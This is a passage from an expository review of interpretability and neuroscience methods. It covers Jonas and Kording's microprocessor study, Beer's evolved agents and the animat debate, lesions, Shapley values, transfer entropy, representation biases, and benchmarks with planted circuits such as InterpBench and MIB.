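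Benster also describes a better experiment. Researchers could vary the voltages on one transistor until they knew how it worked, then do the same for small groups of transistors to discover the logic gates. They could then study circuits such as adders, and finally use the wiring diagram to put the modules together. A one-bit adder has three inputs, so eight trials would give its complete table of results. A full adder for two bytes and a carry has 17 inputs and needs 131,072 trials. That is easy in a simulation, though the researcher would want a general rule instead of a table that long. This plan would probably succeed on the chip, but it requires researchers to find the boundaries of each module. Benster concedes that we don't know what the brain's modules are, or whether a hierarchy of modules can describe the brain at all.

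### What follows from the failures

Jonas and Kording ask how anyone could expect methods that fail on a simple processor to work on a brain. This inference is sound only if the processor is easier in every respect that matters to the method. The processor is smaller, less noisy and more accessible, but the independence of its levels may make it harder for any method that relates parts to behaviour. Failure on the chip therefore doesn't prove that the same methods fail on brains or trained networks.

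A more limited argument doesn't depend on that comparison. Researchers sometimes infer that a unit represents brightness because it is tuned to brightness, or that it serves a behaviour because the behaviour fails without it. The chip provides counterexamples to both inferences. Either might still be reliable in another kind of system, but someone would have to show that it is.

The study also did not measure how close the methods came to the known answer. Jonas and Kording knew that answer before they started, and they judged for themselves that the results fell well short of it. They applied each method in its standard form and did not try to combine the results or follow up the promising ones. A harder test of the methods would have been to give the simulation to a team that had never studied electronics and let them choose their own experiments. Jonas and Kording conclude only that neuroscientists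 would not understand a processor with their current approaches, and they leave open the possibility that better ones could succeed.

*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) draws a stronger lesson. It argues that interpretability research on AI repeats the mistake when it uses attention maps, probes and activation patching, because it maps correlations in systems without a prior theory of what their structures do. The demand for a theory agrees with what Jonas and Kording say about adders. But activation patching measures a causal effect rather than a correlation, because it replaces part of a network's activity with activity from another input and records how the output changes. Jonas and Kording did not try anything like it on the chip.

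They also proposed a more constructive use for the processor, as a standing test for new methods. *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series* (2022) used it this way, with the same simulator and the same three games. It disturbed single transistors and recorded which other transistors' voltages changed within half a clock tick. It then used the resulting list of causes and effects both to train an algorithm that infers causes from recordings and to check the algorithm's answers. The wiring diagram alone would not have been enough, because it doesn't distinguish cause from effect. This known answer covers much less than the hierarchy from instructions down to transistors, but it lets researchers count an algorithm's mistakes. Similar tests are possible on evolved agents and on trained networks, and *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022)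 discusses those on trained networks.

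## The sceptical view: an invented agent may say nothing about a large model

A test on a small system is useful only if some of what we learn from it also applies to the system we want to understand. Sceptics doubt that any of it does when researchers have invented the agent, its body and its world. Biologists and roboticists argued about this long before anyone tried to interpret a language model, and Beer's circle-catcher was one of their main examples.

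In 1978, the philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested that people looking for general principles of cognition should invent a whole simple creature, such as a Martian three-wheeled iguana. He thought modelling a real turtle would bog them down in the peculiarities of turtles. In *Animals Versus Animats*, Webb (2009) asked why they should not model the real iguana. An animat is a simulated or robotic animal.

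### Webb's objection

Webb argued that people build animats to represent mechanisms they think matter in living things, however loosely, so an animat is a model that expresses a hypothesis about animals. For its results to be relevant to biology, someone must eventually make a claim about how real animals work. To test that claim, they have to specify how the parts of the model correspond to the parts of the animal. Beer gave no such specification, because his agent has no counterpart in nature. Yet he wrote that the work had important implications for our understanding of perception. Webb took this to be an empirical claim, and argued that its relevance depends on how far the agent maps onto real cognitive systems.

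Because her own robots map onto a real animal, she can use them to test hypotheses about how crickets find their way towards a sound. If a robot turns towards a song that crickets ignore, something in the hypothesis is wrong. The robots also led to new hypotheses, and later studies supported some and contradicted others. By contrast, no observation of an animal could show that Beer was wrong about interneuron 12.

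Webb argued in 2001 that researchers can't assume a model is general, although generality might emerge from studying specific cases. For AI, this suggests that anyone who wants to know how language models keep track of grammar should study language models.

*Some virtues of modeling with both hands*, one of the commentaries on her paper, gives another reason to start from the real mechanism. A model checked only against behaviour may produce that behaviour in a different way from real organisms. Likewise, an evolved agent and a large model may solve the same task in different ways.

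### Models that have no target

In *Animats in the Modeling Ecosystem*, Barandiaran and Chemero reply that Webb's standard suits only mechanistic models, such as the cricket robot, whose variables match things researchers can observe in the animal. A functional model matches only the behaviour, and a generic model explores principles shared by many complex systems. They put Beer's agent in a fourth category, conceptual models, which researchers build from theories to find out what those theories imply. Such a model is useful if it exposes a contradiction, leads researchers to make a definition more precise or shows that one idea does not follow from another.

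Their example is the Baldwin effect, the idea that learning can influence evolution even though offspring don't inherit what their parents learned. The effect depends on small changes that accumulate over many generations, so it is hard to study in fossils or work out by reasoning alone. In 1987, Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan demonstrated it in a simulation, which revived interest in the subject. Modelling a particular species would not have improved the demonstration.

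Bullock, in *In Defense of the Abstracted Animat*, makes a similar point with the Hawk–Dove game, a model of conflict that is plainly relevant to biology but describes neither hawks nor doves. Suppose two animals meet over food worth 2, and an injury costs 6. Two Doves share the food and get 1 each. A Hawk takes everything from a Dove. When two Hawks fight, each has an even chance of gaining 2 or losing 6, so each averages −2. In a population of Doves, a single Hawk gets 2 while the others get 1, so Hawks spread. In a population of Hawks, a single Dove gets 0 while the others average −2, so Doves spread. If $p$ is the proportion of Hawks, the two strategies do equally well when

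$$-2p + 2(1-p) = 1-p$$

which gives $p = 1/3$. The average payoff is then two-thirds, although everyone would get 1 if they were all Doves. Peaceful behaviour can therefore be best for the group and still lose ground to aggression.

The Hawk–Dove game is a good reply to the demand that a model have a target species, but the comparison makes Beer's agent seem more widely applicable than he showed it to be. The game's conclusion follows from a few stated assumptions about payoffs, so a biologist can check whether a particular species meets them. The circle-catcher's behaviour follows from the parameters of one network, and Beer left open which other networks would behave the same way.

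Bullock also agrees with much of what Webb says. He distrusts studying artificial worlds for their own sake when researchers have forgotten the question that prompted them, and he warns against treating a simulation as a laboratory that supplies evidence about nature. Noble and de Pinedo, in *Iguana modelling is not the only game in town*, likewise accept that artificial creatures are models, but they defend abstract models, including Beer's, as a way to try out a new approach. Seth (2009), in *Don't throw the baby iguana out with the bathwater*, argues that deliberately departing from a real animal can even make a model relevant to biology.

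Beer and Williams replied in *Animals and Animats: Why Not Both Iguanas?* According to Brancazio and Meyer's account of Beer's method, the target of such a model is usually a concept or a supposed cognitive ability. The circle-catcher's target was the assumption that an agent needs internal detectors to sort objects by shape.

This answers Webb if Beer claims only to have tested a concept. But anyone who goes on to say how animals perceive, or how a language model classifies its input, is making a claim about a particular kind of system, so Webb's demand for a mapping applies.

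An evolved agent has an advantage in AI that it lacks in biology, because it is only a model of an animal but is a real artificial neural network, as a language model is. A claim about all such networks must therefore hold for both. But this helps only with claims that general, and most of what we want to know about language models is more specific.

### Will the approach scale up?

In his commentary on Beer, Edelman doubted that the approach would scale up without representations. Beer's analysis might be correct for an agent that catches falling circles but useless for explaining more demanding abilities. Clark and Josefa Toribio had earlier called some problems "representation-hungry", meaning that explaining how a system solves them seems to require representations. The usual examples include language, memory and group coordination. A sentence, for instance, can refer to something absent,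 past or impossible. Brancazio and Meyer trace Beer's whole programme to the challenge posed by such problems.

Beer and Williams later studied an agent that had to remember the size of an object after it had gone, and the results partly support both sides. Dynamical analysis worked on this task, so it is not limited to cases where the object is in view. But neurons in the agent carried information about the missing object, as Edelman would expect. As tasks depend more on representation, dynamical analysis may continue to work and find more representations.

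Bullock points out that whether a task requires memory depends on the agent's other equipment. An animal may have to remember where it has looked for food, but an agent with live satellite pictures of the area could look again. Similarly, many language models can consult stored activity from every earlier word when they process a new one, so they may not need to carry a fact forward in a continually changing state the way Beer's agent did. A mechanism that is necessary in the small agent could therefore be unnecessary in the large model, or vice versa.

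Critics can also point to a difference in how the networks were found. Gradient descent can adjust thousands of parameters together even when each contributes almost nothing, while a small mutation to one such parameter would hardly affect an evolved agent's score. If many mechanisms would solve a task, the two methods may favour different ones. Anyone who applies a lesson from one kind of network to the other is assuming that this doesn't affect the lesson, which experiments would need to test.

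The circle-catcher also has a body, which it can move to make a small difference between shapes easier to detect. A language model that learns to predict a fixed text can't change its input this way, because the next word will be the same whatever it predicts. Beer's conclusion that part of the mechanism lies outside the network therefore hardly applies to that stage of training. It applies better when a model writes a program, runs it and uses the result to decide what to do next.

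The narrowness of the task may matter even more. The circle-catcher uses width only to decide where to move, so it does not need a separate state that stands for width. If the same network also had to name the object, compare it with another and predict where it would land, a single internal state that represented width could serve all of these tasks, and a search might favour it because it would save neurons. Large models learn many tasks at once, so the lack of any obvious width signal in Beer's agent is weak evidence about whether large models have such signals.

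Size affects both how a network works and how hard it is to analyse. A network with few neurons has to use the same ones for several purposes, while a large network has room for several mechanisms that do the same job. Beer found a revealing plot of his agent using three of its sixteen variables. One person could look through all 560 ways to choose three variables from sixteen. With 10,000 variables there are about 167 billion ways, and the best plot might not use individual neurons at all.

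Some omissions matter more for brains than for AI. Chirimuuta asks whether computational and dynamical approaches to neuroscience miss something critical because neural systems are always changing. The weights of Beer's agent stay fixed during its trials. This is a serious simplification of a brain but a much less serious one of a language model whose weights stay fixed in use, though it leaves out everything that happens during training.

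### When the missing details do not matter

No list of differences is enough to rule out an inference, since every model differs from its target. Physicists explain the flow of real fluids with models that consist of simple particles moving on a grid, with far fewer grid points than a fluid has molecules. The philosophers Robert Batterman and Collin Rice argue that such a model can explain flow because it has the three features that flow requires:

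- What happens at each point depends only on what is nearby (locality).
- Collisions preserve quantities such as mass and momentum (conservation).
- The rules do not favour particular directions (symmetry).

Water, oil and the grid model all have these features. They belong to the same universality class, a set of systems that behave alike on a large scale despite differences in detail. Batterman and Rice call the grid model a minimal model. The explanation depends on showing why the other details make no difference, so observing that the model and the fluid move in similar ways is not enough.

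Brancazio, Segundo-Ortin and McGivern, in *Approaching Minimal Cognition*, call Beer's agents a paradigm of a minimal model. But they also describe McGivern's argument that simplicity alone does not make a system a minimal model. McGivern reasons that if a minimal model explains cognition because it belongs to the same class as its target, then the model must itself be cognitive. Anyone who denies that it is cognitive has to explain its usefulness some other way.

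Brancazio and Meyer address this challenge with oil droplets that move by themselves. The droplets follow chemical gradients, as bacteria do, and can find the shortest way through a maze when a suitable chemical spreads from the exit. They also leave trails of waste that they later avoid. Slime moulds avoid their own trails too, which saves them from searching the same ground twice. But when a slime mould has no unexplored ground left, it stops avoiding its trails. The droplets can't adjust like this. Their avoidance is a side effect of a chemical reaction and does nothing to sustain them.

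The slime mould and the droplet behave alike under one condition and differently under another. Brancazio and Meyer conclude that similar behaviour doesn't put two systems in the same universality class. They count behaviour as cognitive only if it serves the needs of the system producing it, and they think systems meet those needs in too many different ways for cognitive behaviour to share a set of essential features. Batterman and Rice's account therefore doesn't apply to cognition, and Beer's agents are not minimal models in that sense. The agents can still be valuable, because they show what a behaviour may not require and because a dynamical analysis can explain how the behaviour arises in the agent itself.

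Their argument rules out a general licence for moving from a simple agent to cognition as a whole. It leaves room for narrower phenomena, such as the switching of the one-neuron memory. Let $x$ be the distance of the neuron's state from 2.24, where two of its equilibria merge, and $\mu$ the amount by which the input exceeds the threshold of 1.07. For small values of both, the neuron's equation reduces to

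$$\frac{dx}{dt} \approx \mu + 0.35\,x^2$$

The state moves slowly past $x = 0$, where only $\mu$ pushes it along. The time it needs to get through is approximately

$$T \approx \frac{\pi}{\sqrt{0.35\,\mu}} \approx \frac{5.3}{\sqrt{\mu}}$$

An input 0.04 above the threshold takes about 26 time units to switch the neuron, and an input 0.01 above it takes about 53, so reducing the excess to a quarter doubles the delay. Almost any smooth system that switches through a saddle-node bifurcation follows the same rule, however many variables it has, because only one direction matters near the bifurcation. The system's other details change the coefficient 0.35 but not the square-root relationship.

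In this case, one neuron can help explain a network of a million if the large network switches in the same way. Researchers could check this by measuring how the large network's delays change as its input approaches the threshold. The rule would not apply to a language model that calculates each word in a fixed number of layers, because it always takes the same number of steps per word.

### What a small agent can establish

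The safest conclusion to draw from a small agent is that a behaviour does not require a particular mechanism. A single system that does $B$ without $M$ refutes the claim that every system that does $B$ must contain $M$, even if that system is small, artificial or rare. The memory neuron is a counterexample to the idea that memory needs a separate store.

Researchers still have to show that the agent does $B$ and lacks $M$, and both can be harder than they look. Fitzpatrick, in *Anatomy of a Martian Iguana*, evolved agents for Beer's task with the same arrangement of neurons but a wider fan of sensor rays. To find out which sensors mattered, he made one at a time detect the opposite shape from the others. Blinding a sensor instead would also have disturbed the agent's ability to follow the object. Only two of the seven sensors played a significant part in telling the shapes apart. Their periods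 of activity overlapped with a diamond but were separated by a gap with a circle. When Fitzpatrick artificially changed the length of the gap, the agent switched from approach to avoidance.

Every agent he evolved for this task relied on width in some way. He then tried to evolve agents to separate circles from diamonds of the same width, but had only limited success, and the best agent was not very robust. The original agents therefore disprove less than they seem to, because they show that a network can tell wide objects from narrow ones without an obvious internal detector, but not that it can tell smooth shapes from pointed ones.

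Fitzpatrick also had trouble deciding whether his agent lacked representations. He found two interneurons that mattered at a particular stage of each trial, when slightly changing the state of either one could make the agent treat a diamond as a circle. Their states correlated with the shape and affected what the agent did, which are two of the things people expect of a representation. He rejected the word because the effect was brief and involved different neurons when the object started on the other side. Under a less demanding definition, a representation could be brief and involve different neurons in different trials. His agent does show that the task can be done without a lasting representation in a fixed set of neurons.

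A small agent can also show that a method fails, though this conclusion is a little weaker. In Fitzpatrick's agent, the activity of all five interneurons correlated with the object's width, but pushing three of them had little effect at any time. As far as small pushes can show, those three carried information about width without helping the agent to use it. It is therefore not safe to assume in general that a neuron helps to use the information it carries. Anyone who argues that the assumption holds in large networks needs evidence from large networks. Their defence is stronger if the method depends on size. A method that needs thousands of neurons to produce a reliable average, for instance, could fail on five but work in a larger network.

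Finding a mechanism in a small agent is only weak evidence that a large model uses it too. Some builders of simple models have themselves warned against such comparisons. In *Never Mind the Iguana, What About the Tortoise?*, Husbands (2009) recalls the exploratory models of the neurophysiologist Grey Walter, who drew on Pavlov's studies of conditioned reflexes but did not model a specific animal. Walter wrote that his models were so simple that any more detailed comparison with living creatures would be "purely conjectural".

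Even two agents built for nearly the same task can differ in ways that matter to the explanation. When Fitzpatrick swapped a falling circle for a diamond early in the fall, his agent responded to the new shape, but after a certain point it was committed and the swap made no difference. Beer's agent became committed, lost its commitment and became committed again. The wider fan of rays may account for some of this difference. A researcher who had analysed only one of these agents could easily have been wrong about the other, and the two agents resemble each other far more than either resembles a language model.

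Results from a small agent can still suggest what to look for in a large model. Beer's result raises the possibility that a language model's commitment to an answer also comes and goes. To test this, researchers would have to change a fact at different points in the text the model processes and record which changes alter its answer.

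## Do lesions and correlations show what a part does?

Evolved agents and trained networks are a fairer test of neuroscience methods than the microprocessor, because they have no separation between hardware and program. Researchers have tried lesions, measures of information flow and analyses of activity on networks whose mechanisms they could check, because they either worked them out from the wiring or built them in.

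### A neuron that switches between two behaviours

In *Emergence of Memory-Driven Command Neurons in Evolved Artificial Agents*, Aharonov-Barki, Beker and Ruppin (1999) evolved agents that look for food in a simulated arena. *Evolutionary Autonomous Agents* (Ruppin, 2001), a review of such work for neuroscientists, describes the arena as a grid of 30 by 30 cells. It contains 250 pieces of poison, scattered everywhere, and 30 pieces of food, all in one corner. An agent lives for 150 steps, and at each step it can go forward, turn or try to eat. Its score is the food it eats minus the poison it eats, divided by the amount of food available.

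The agent senses only its own cell and the three cells ahead, and these sensors can't tell food from poison. A smell sensor can, but only for an item directly under the agent. Otherwise its reading is random. The network has 15 to 50 neurons, each either on or off.

Successful agents alternate between exploring and grazing. While exploring, an agent walks in straight lines and ignores items to its side. While grazing, it turns to check nearby items and stays in a small area. To find out what controlled the switch, the researchers clamped neurons, holding a neuron's activity at a fixed value while the agent moved around. In each successful agent they found a neuron that made the agent explore when held on and graze when held off, wherever the agent was. They called it a command neuron, after single cells that trigger whole patterns of behaviour in crayfish, sea slugs and other animals.

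The command neuron's activity also matched the agent's location. It was usually off in the food zone and on elsewhere, so a neuroscientist who plotted its activity on a map of the arena would probably call it a place cell. This pattern appeared both in agents that had evolved with a sensor for their coordinates and in agents that had evolved without one. When the researchers moved the food to another part of the arena, the map of the neuron's activity moved with it in agents without the sensor, but stayed the same in agents with the sensor, so those agents grazed in the old corner and scored almost nothing.

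The agents without a position sensor were using memory. Eating switched off the command neuron, which came back on after a variable number of steps. An agent therefore kept grazing while it was finding food and went exploring when it had found none for a while. The neuron's activity matched the agent's location only because food was in one place. Its tuning curve was accurate but could lead a researcher to the wrong explanation, as with the transistors that seemed tuned to brightness.

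The network is deterministic, so the variable delay must come from outside it. The researchers traced it to the random placement of items and the random readings of the smell sensor. In the best agent, the neuron had about a 51% chance of switching back on at each step if the agent sensed a wall, and about an 8% chance otherwise. When the researchers removed all the poison, which should have made the task easier, the timing became distorted and performance fell by 10%. Anyone studying this agent in a simplified arena would have seen an altered mechanism. People who test language models on short artificial prompts take a similar risk.

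### What single lesions miss

In one agent without a position sensor, Aharonov-Barki and colleagues clamped each interneuron in turn to its average activity. Only clamping the command neuron changed the score significantly. The test missed the role of the other interneurons, whose joint activity drives the command neuron's memory. The researchers knew of this role from the network's structure. They drew a simplified diagram in which a single constant input replaced all the other interneurons, and warned that a network built this way would not work.

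The choice of lesion may also have hidden part of what these interneurons did. Most of them helped to set the level at which other neurons became active. A neuron clamped to its average still supplies its average contribution, so this lesion leaves much of that role intact, whereas clamping the neuron to zero would have removed that contribution.

When the food zone was in the middle of the arena, agents evolved to walk in diagonals. They still switched between two kinds of behaviour, but the researchers couldn't find a single command neuron responsible for the switch.

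Ruppin gives redundancy as a general reason to distrust single lesions. If two neurons can do the same job, removing only one won't show what it does. His group therefore began removing several neurons at once. Their Functional Contribution Algorithm uses an agent's performance after many such lesions to give each neuron a number for its contribution to each task. It chooses the numbers that best predict the effects of new combinations of lesions. The algorithm worked very well on the foraging agents. In more complex agents, no set of individual contributions could predict performance accurately, so the algorithm also needed numbers for particular groups of neurons. Ruppin took this as strong evidence that assigning each task to a set of separate regions grossly oversimplifies how such networks work.

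The group later scored multiple lesions with the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised to divide a payoff among players who earn it together. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ neurons, and let $v(S)$ be the agent's performance when only the neurons in the set $S$ are working. The Shapley value of neuron $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

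The term in brackets is the improvement from adding neuron $i$ to a network in which only the neurons in $S$ are working. The fraction weights each set so that the result is the average improvement over every possible order of switching the neurons on one by one.

Suppose an agent scores 1 if either neuron A or neuron B works, and 0 if neither does. Removing A changes nothing, because B still works. A neuron's Shapley value is its average contribution when the neurons are switched on one at a time, in every possible order. If A comes first, it raises the score from 0 to 1, and if it comes second, it adds nothing. Its Shapley value is therefore one half, and so is B's, even though removing either neuron alone would show no effect.

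The Shapley value has a blind spot of its own, which appears when we compare this case with two others.

| What the behaviour needs | Loss from removing A alone | Shapley value of A |
|---|---|---|
| Either A or B | 0 | 1/2 |
| Both A and B | 1 | 1/2 |
| A only | 1 | 1 |

Lesioning a single neuron doesn't show whether it works alone or needs a partner. Its Shapley value does, but doesn't show whether the other neuron is a partner or a substitute. Together, the two measures distinguish all three cases. With more neurons, they will not always be enough, and the researcher may have to look at the effects of particular combinations.

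With three neurons, the numbers can resemble the result from the foraging agent. Suppose the behaviour needs A and either B or C. Single lesions give A a score of 1 and the others 0. The Shapley values are two-thirds for A and one-sixth each for B and C. A is still the most important neuron, but a third of the credit goes to B and C, which seemed to do nothing under single lesions.

The main practical difficulty is the number of lesions to test. A network of 10 neurons has 1,024 possible sets of working neurons, few enough to test them all in a simulation. A network of 50 neurons has about $10^{15}$. Researchers can estimate the Shapley values from a random sample of the orders in which neurons could be added, but each estimate still takes many runs of the network, and a language model has far more than 50 parts.

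Even exact values would show only how much each neuron contributes, not what it does. The evidence that the command neuron switches the agent between exploring and grazing came from clamping the neuron in each state and watching how the agent moved. Like Beer's timed cut in the circle-catcher, this tested for specific effects.

### Does information flow follow the wiring?

Instead of damaging a network, researchers can record its activity and try to infer which neurons influence which. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami (2020), in *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?*, tested a popular measure for this purpose. Transfer entropy is a more general relative of Granger causality, which Jonas and Kording had used on the chip. It measures how much the present state of neuron $X$ reduces our uncertainty about the next state of neuron $Z$, once we know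 the present state of $Z$:

$$TE_{X \to Z} = H(Z_{t+1} \mid Z_t) - H(Z_{t+1} \mid Z_t, X_t)$$

Here $H$ is entropy in bits, as in the measure of representation that Marstaller and colleagues used.

Transfer entropy can be zero from every input that affects a part, as a simple example shows. Let $X$ and $Y$ be independent fair coin flips, repeated at every step, and let $Z$ compute their exclusive-or, $Z_{t+1} = X_t \oplus Y_t$, so that it comes on when exactly one of them was on. Before we know either input, $Z$ is equally likely to be on or off, which is one bit of uncertainty. If we learn that $X$ is on, $Z$ will be the opposite of $Y$, which is equally likely to be on or off. The uncertainty is still one bit, so the transfer entropy from $X$ is $1 - 1 = 0$. By symmetry, the transfer entropy from $Y$ is also zero, even though the two inputs together completely determine $Z$.

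Transfer entropy partly fails for an "and" gate. If $Z$ comes on only when both inputs were on, it is on a quarter of the time, and its entropy is about 0.81 bits. Learning that $X$ is off leaves no uncertainty about $Z$, and learning that $X$ is on leaves one bit, so the average is half a bit. The transfer entropy from $X$ is therefore $0.81 - 0.5 = 0.31$ bits. The transfer entropies from the two inputs add up to 0.62 bits, which leaves 0.19 bits of $Z$'s entropy unexplained.

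Conditioning on the other input solves the exclusive-or problem. If we know $Y$, learning $X$ removes the whole bit of uncertainty about the output. But a researcher has to know which other neuron to include, or try them all. Larger groups require more calculation and much more data.

A lesion would detect this influence, since holding $X$ off would change $Z$ on half of all steps. But when two parts are substitutes, a lesion can miss an influence that transfer entropy detects. If $X$ and $Y$ always carry the same random signal and either can switch $Z$ on, removing one has no effect on $Z$, but the transfer entropy from each to $Z$ is one bit. Using both lesions and recordings can therefore reveal errors that would result from using only one.

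How much this matters depends on how often networks use such logic. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami evolved Markov brains, the networks of on-off neurons and logic gates described earlier, and allowed only gates with two inputs and one output. One task was to detect motion from two neighbouring light sensors, each read at two moments. The other was to identify which of five directions a sound came from, using the difference in its arrival times at two ears. They evolved 100 populations for each task. For motion, 98 populations produced a brain that performed perfectly, and for sound, 71 did.

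They removed each gate in turn and kept those whose loss reduced performance, on average about five gates per brain for motion and seven for sound. From the types of these gates, they estimated how much information flow transfer entropy would miss or misassign. For motion, the estimate was 1.33 bits per brain, against 3.31 bits correctly assigned. For sound, the figures were 2.39 and 3.95 bits. These estimates assume that each gate's inputs are independent coin flips, which is seldom true inside a working network. Because they removed only one gate at a time, they would also have left out any pair of gates that could replace each other.

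For their second test, Tehrani-Saleh and Adami used recordings of the brains performing the task. They calculated the transfer entropy between every pair of neurons, counted any value above zero as an influence, and compared the results with a map of direct influences based on the brains' wiring and logic.

| | Motion detection | Sound localisation |
|---|---|---|
| Real influences detected | 73.1% | 78.7% |
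| False alarms among pairs with no influence | 7.7% | 18.5% |
| Correct detections per brain | 6.8 | 10.1 |
| False alarms per brain | 19.0 | 45.1 |

A false-alarm rate of 7.7% makes the method seem more accurate than it is. Most pairs of neurons don't influence each other, so even a low rate produces many errors. Only about 26% of the influences it identified for motion were real, and about 18% for sound. Some of the identified influences even went from a neuron to one that acts before it.

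Tehrani-Saleh and Adami conclude that the method's accuracy depends strongly on the task. The amount of data may account for part of the difference. Each trial gave four snapshots of the brain, and so three transitions. The 16 motion trials therefore gave 48 transitions, while the 5 sound trials gave only 15. With so few transitions, unrelated neurons can easily appear related. Repeating the trials would not help, because the brains are deterministic and would do the same thing again.

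In other respects the conditions were ideal, because the neurons had no noise and the researchers recorded every one. But the researchers' map of influences was only approximate. Several gates can write to the same neuron, which makes it hard to say what influences what even when all the wiring is known.

### Strong signals and weak ones

Many analyses of activity assume that a network's most important signals are its strongest. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, tested this assumption on networks they had trained to report two features of a list of ones and zeros. One feature was easy, because the network could compute it by adding up weighted inputs. The other was hard, because it depended on combinations of inputs, as exclusive-or does. The networks learned to report both without mistakes on new examples.

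The researchers then examined the last layer before the output, where the network reads off both features in the same way, with a weighted sum. But the easy feature accounted for more than 50% of the variance in the layer's activity, and the hard feature for only about 5%. More neurons responded to the easy feature, and even neurons that carried information about the hard feature usually responded more strongly to the easy one.

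Without noise, a network can read a feature from a weak signal as reliably as from a strong one. Variance grows with the square of a signal's size, so a signal with ten times the variance of another is only about 3.2 times as large. The output layer can compensate by giving the weaker signal a weight about 3.2 times as large.

Principal component analysis, a common way to summarise activity, finds the directions in which activity varies most. In these networks, the first few directions separated the inputs clearly by the easy feature and hardly at all by the hard one. A researcher who didn't know what to look for could reasonably conclude that the network computed only the easy feature. Similarly, when Jonas and Kording reduced the chip's activity to six components, they found its clock but not its adder.

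Comparisons between networks can mislead in the same way. Neuroscientists often compare two systems by checking whether inputs that produce similar activity in one also do so in the other. By this measure, a network that computed both features looked almost the same as one that computed only the easy feature. Networks trained on the same hard task didn't look particularly similar, even though they gave the same answers.

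Lampinen and colleagues found two main causes. Networks tend to learn simple features first, and whatever they learn first ends up with the stronger signal. When the researchers trained a network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but did not close. The remaining gap comes partly from the fact that a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. For example, it can divide up the inputs to an exclusive-or differently, and each division leaves a different pattern of activity. A network can mix these patterns, which spreads the signal over many directions. They also found similar biases in transformers, the type of network behind language models, and between features that differed in how common they were rather than how complex.

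A probe would have worked better than principal component analysis, because it could read the hard feature with a weighted sum, as the output layer does, but only if someone had trained it on that feature. Decoding can therefore find a weak signal that a researcher already suspects, but a researcher who uses only methods that rank signals by strength may never suspect it is there.

How strongly a single neuron responds to one kind of stimulus is also a poor guide to its importance. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* reviews several studies of trained networks in which this selectivity mattered far less than neuroscientists have long assumed. In these studies, networks with strongly selective neurons sometimes performed worse.

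### Language models with planted circuits

Researchers have built small models of the same type as language models, with mechanisms chosen in advance, so that they have a known answer to test methods against. Tracr, for example, can translate a short program into the weights of a transformer. The resulting network computes exactly what the program specifies, but most of its weights and activations are zero, and it has no superposition. A method that works on such a network may work only because the network is unusually tidy.

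Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained more realistic networks to follow the same programs. They assigned each step of a program to a particular part of a new transformer. During training, they copied that part's activity from one input to another, made the matching change in the program, and adjusted the weights until the network and the program gave the same output. In earlier work that used only this method, unassigned parts of the network often still influenced the output. Gupta and colleagues therefore also copied the activity of unassigned parts and penalised any change in the output. They produced 86 models with known circuits and with weights distributed much like those of an ordinarily trained network.

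They used 16 of these models to compare five methods for finding circuits, and a method called ACDC did best. ACDC removes connections one at a time and restores any whose removal more than barely changes the output, so it tests later connections in a network that has already lost earlier ones. This helps when two parts can substitute for each other, because removing the first makes the second essential. But the resulting circuit would contain only one of them.

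A faster method, edge attribution patching, did poorly. It uses gradients to estimate the effect of changing each connection without making the change. A more careful version averages the gradients over several steps between two inputs, and its results were statistically indistinguishable from ACDC's. Gupta and colleagues noticed that their models had very small gradients, possibly because training continued until every copying test succeeded. The faster method's poor result may therefore reflect how they planted the circuits.

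The planted circuits are artificial in other ways too. Each model performs a single small task, while a language model performs many with the same weights. The models have too few features to show superposition, so the researchers did not use them to test methods for finding features. Setting the activity of unassigned parts to zero, which was not done in training, sometimes affected the output. Gupta and colleagues say the planted circuits may therefore not be entirely true, though many researchers consider setting activity to zero unreliable.

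They argue that the models are still useful as a minimum standard, because a method that can't find the circuit here won't give faithful results on a leading language model. The small gradients weaken this argument, since a method could fail here for a reason that doesn't apply to ordinary models.

*MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), tested methods on one small model trained with a planted circuit and on four real language models, ranging from GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters) to Llama 3.1 (8 billion). The planted circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the answer is "Mary".

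For the planted circuit, the score is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen connection in the circuit above one outside it. Guessing should give about 0.5 and a perfect method 1. For the real models there is no known circuit, so Mueller and colleagues measured whether a proposed circuit $C$ behaves like the full model $M$. They replaced everything outside the circuit with activity from a different input and calculated

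$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the answer for the other input, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every part replaced. A circuit that fully reproduces the preference has an $f$ of 1. The score is the average distance of $f$ from 1 over circuits of many sizes, so 0 is best.

| Method | Planted circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2, names (lower is better) | Qwen 2.5, names (lower is better) | Llama 3.1, hard science questions (lower is better) |
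|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Replacing each connection's activity in turn | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| The same, averaged between two inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| The same, averaged between two sets of activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| Similarity between connected parts, with no intervention | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.76 |

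The best methods clearly beat chance on the planted circuit, but a score of 0.81 still leaves many connections in the wrong order. Small differences in this column mean little, because it covers a single model and the random ranking scored 0.44.

Replacing each connection's activity in turn scored 0.28, which is the most surprising result. Although this method measures exactly the effects that attribution patching only estimates, it ranked most of the true connections below the false ones. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. They had to use fewer examples because the method is slow, and the effects of changing connections separately may not predict what happens when several change together. The second reason can't be the whole explanation, since attribution patching also scores each connection separately and did much better.

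The method that uses no intervention looks for parts whose output resembles another part's input. It did as well as some of the leading methods on the planted circuit, but on the names task it was close to random in Qwen and worse than random in Gemma and Llama. A researcher who tested it only on the planted circuit would have rated it much higher.

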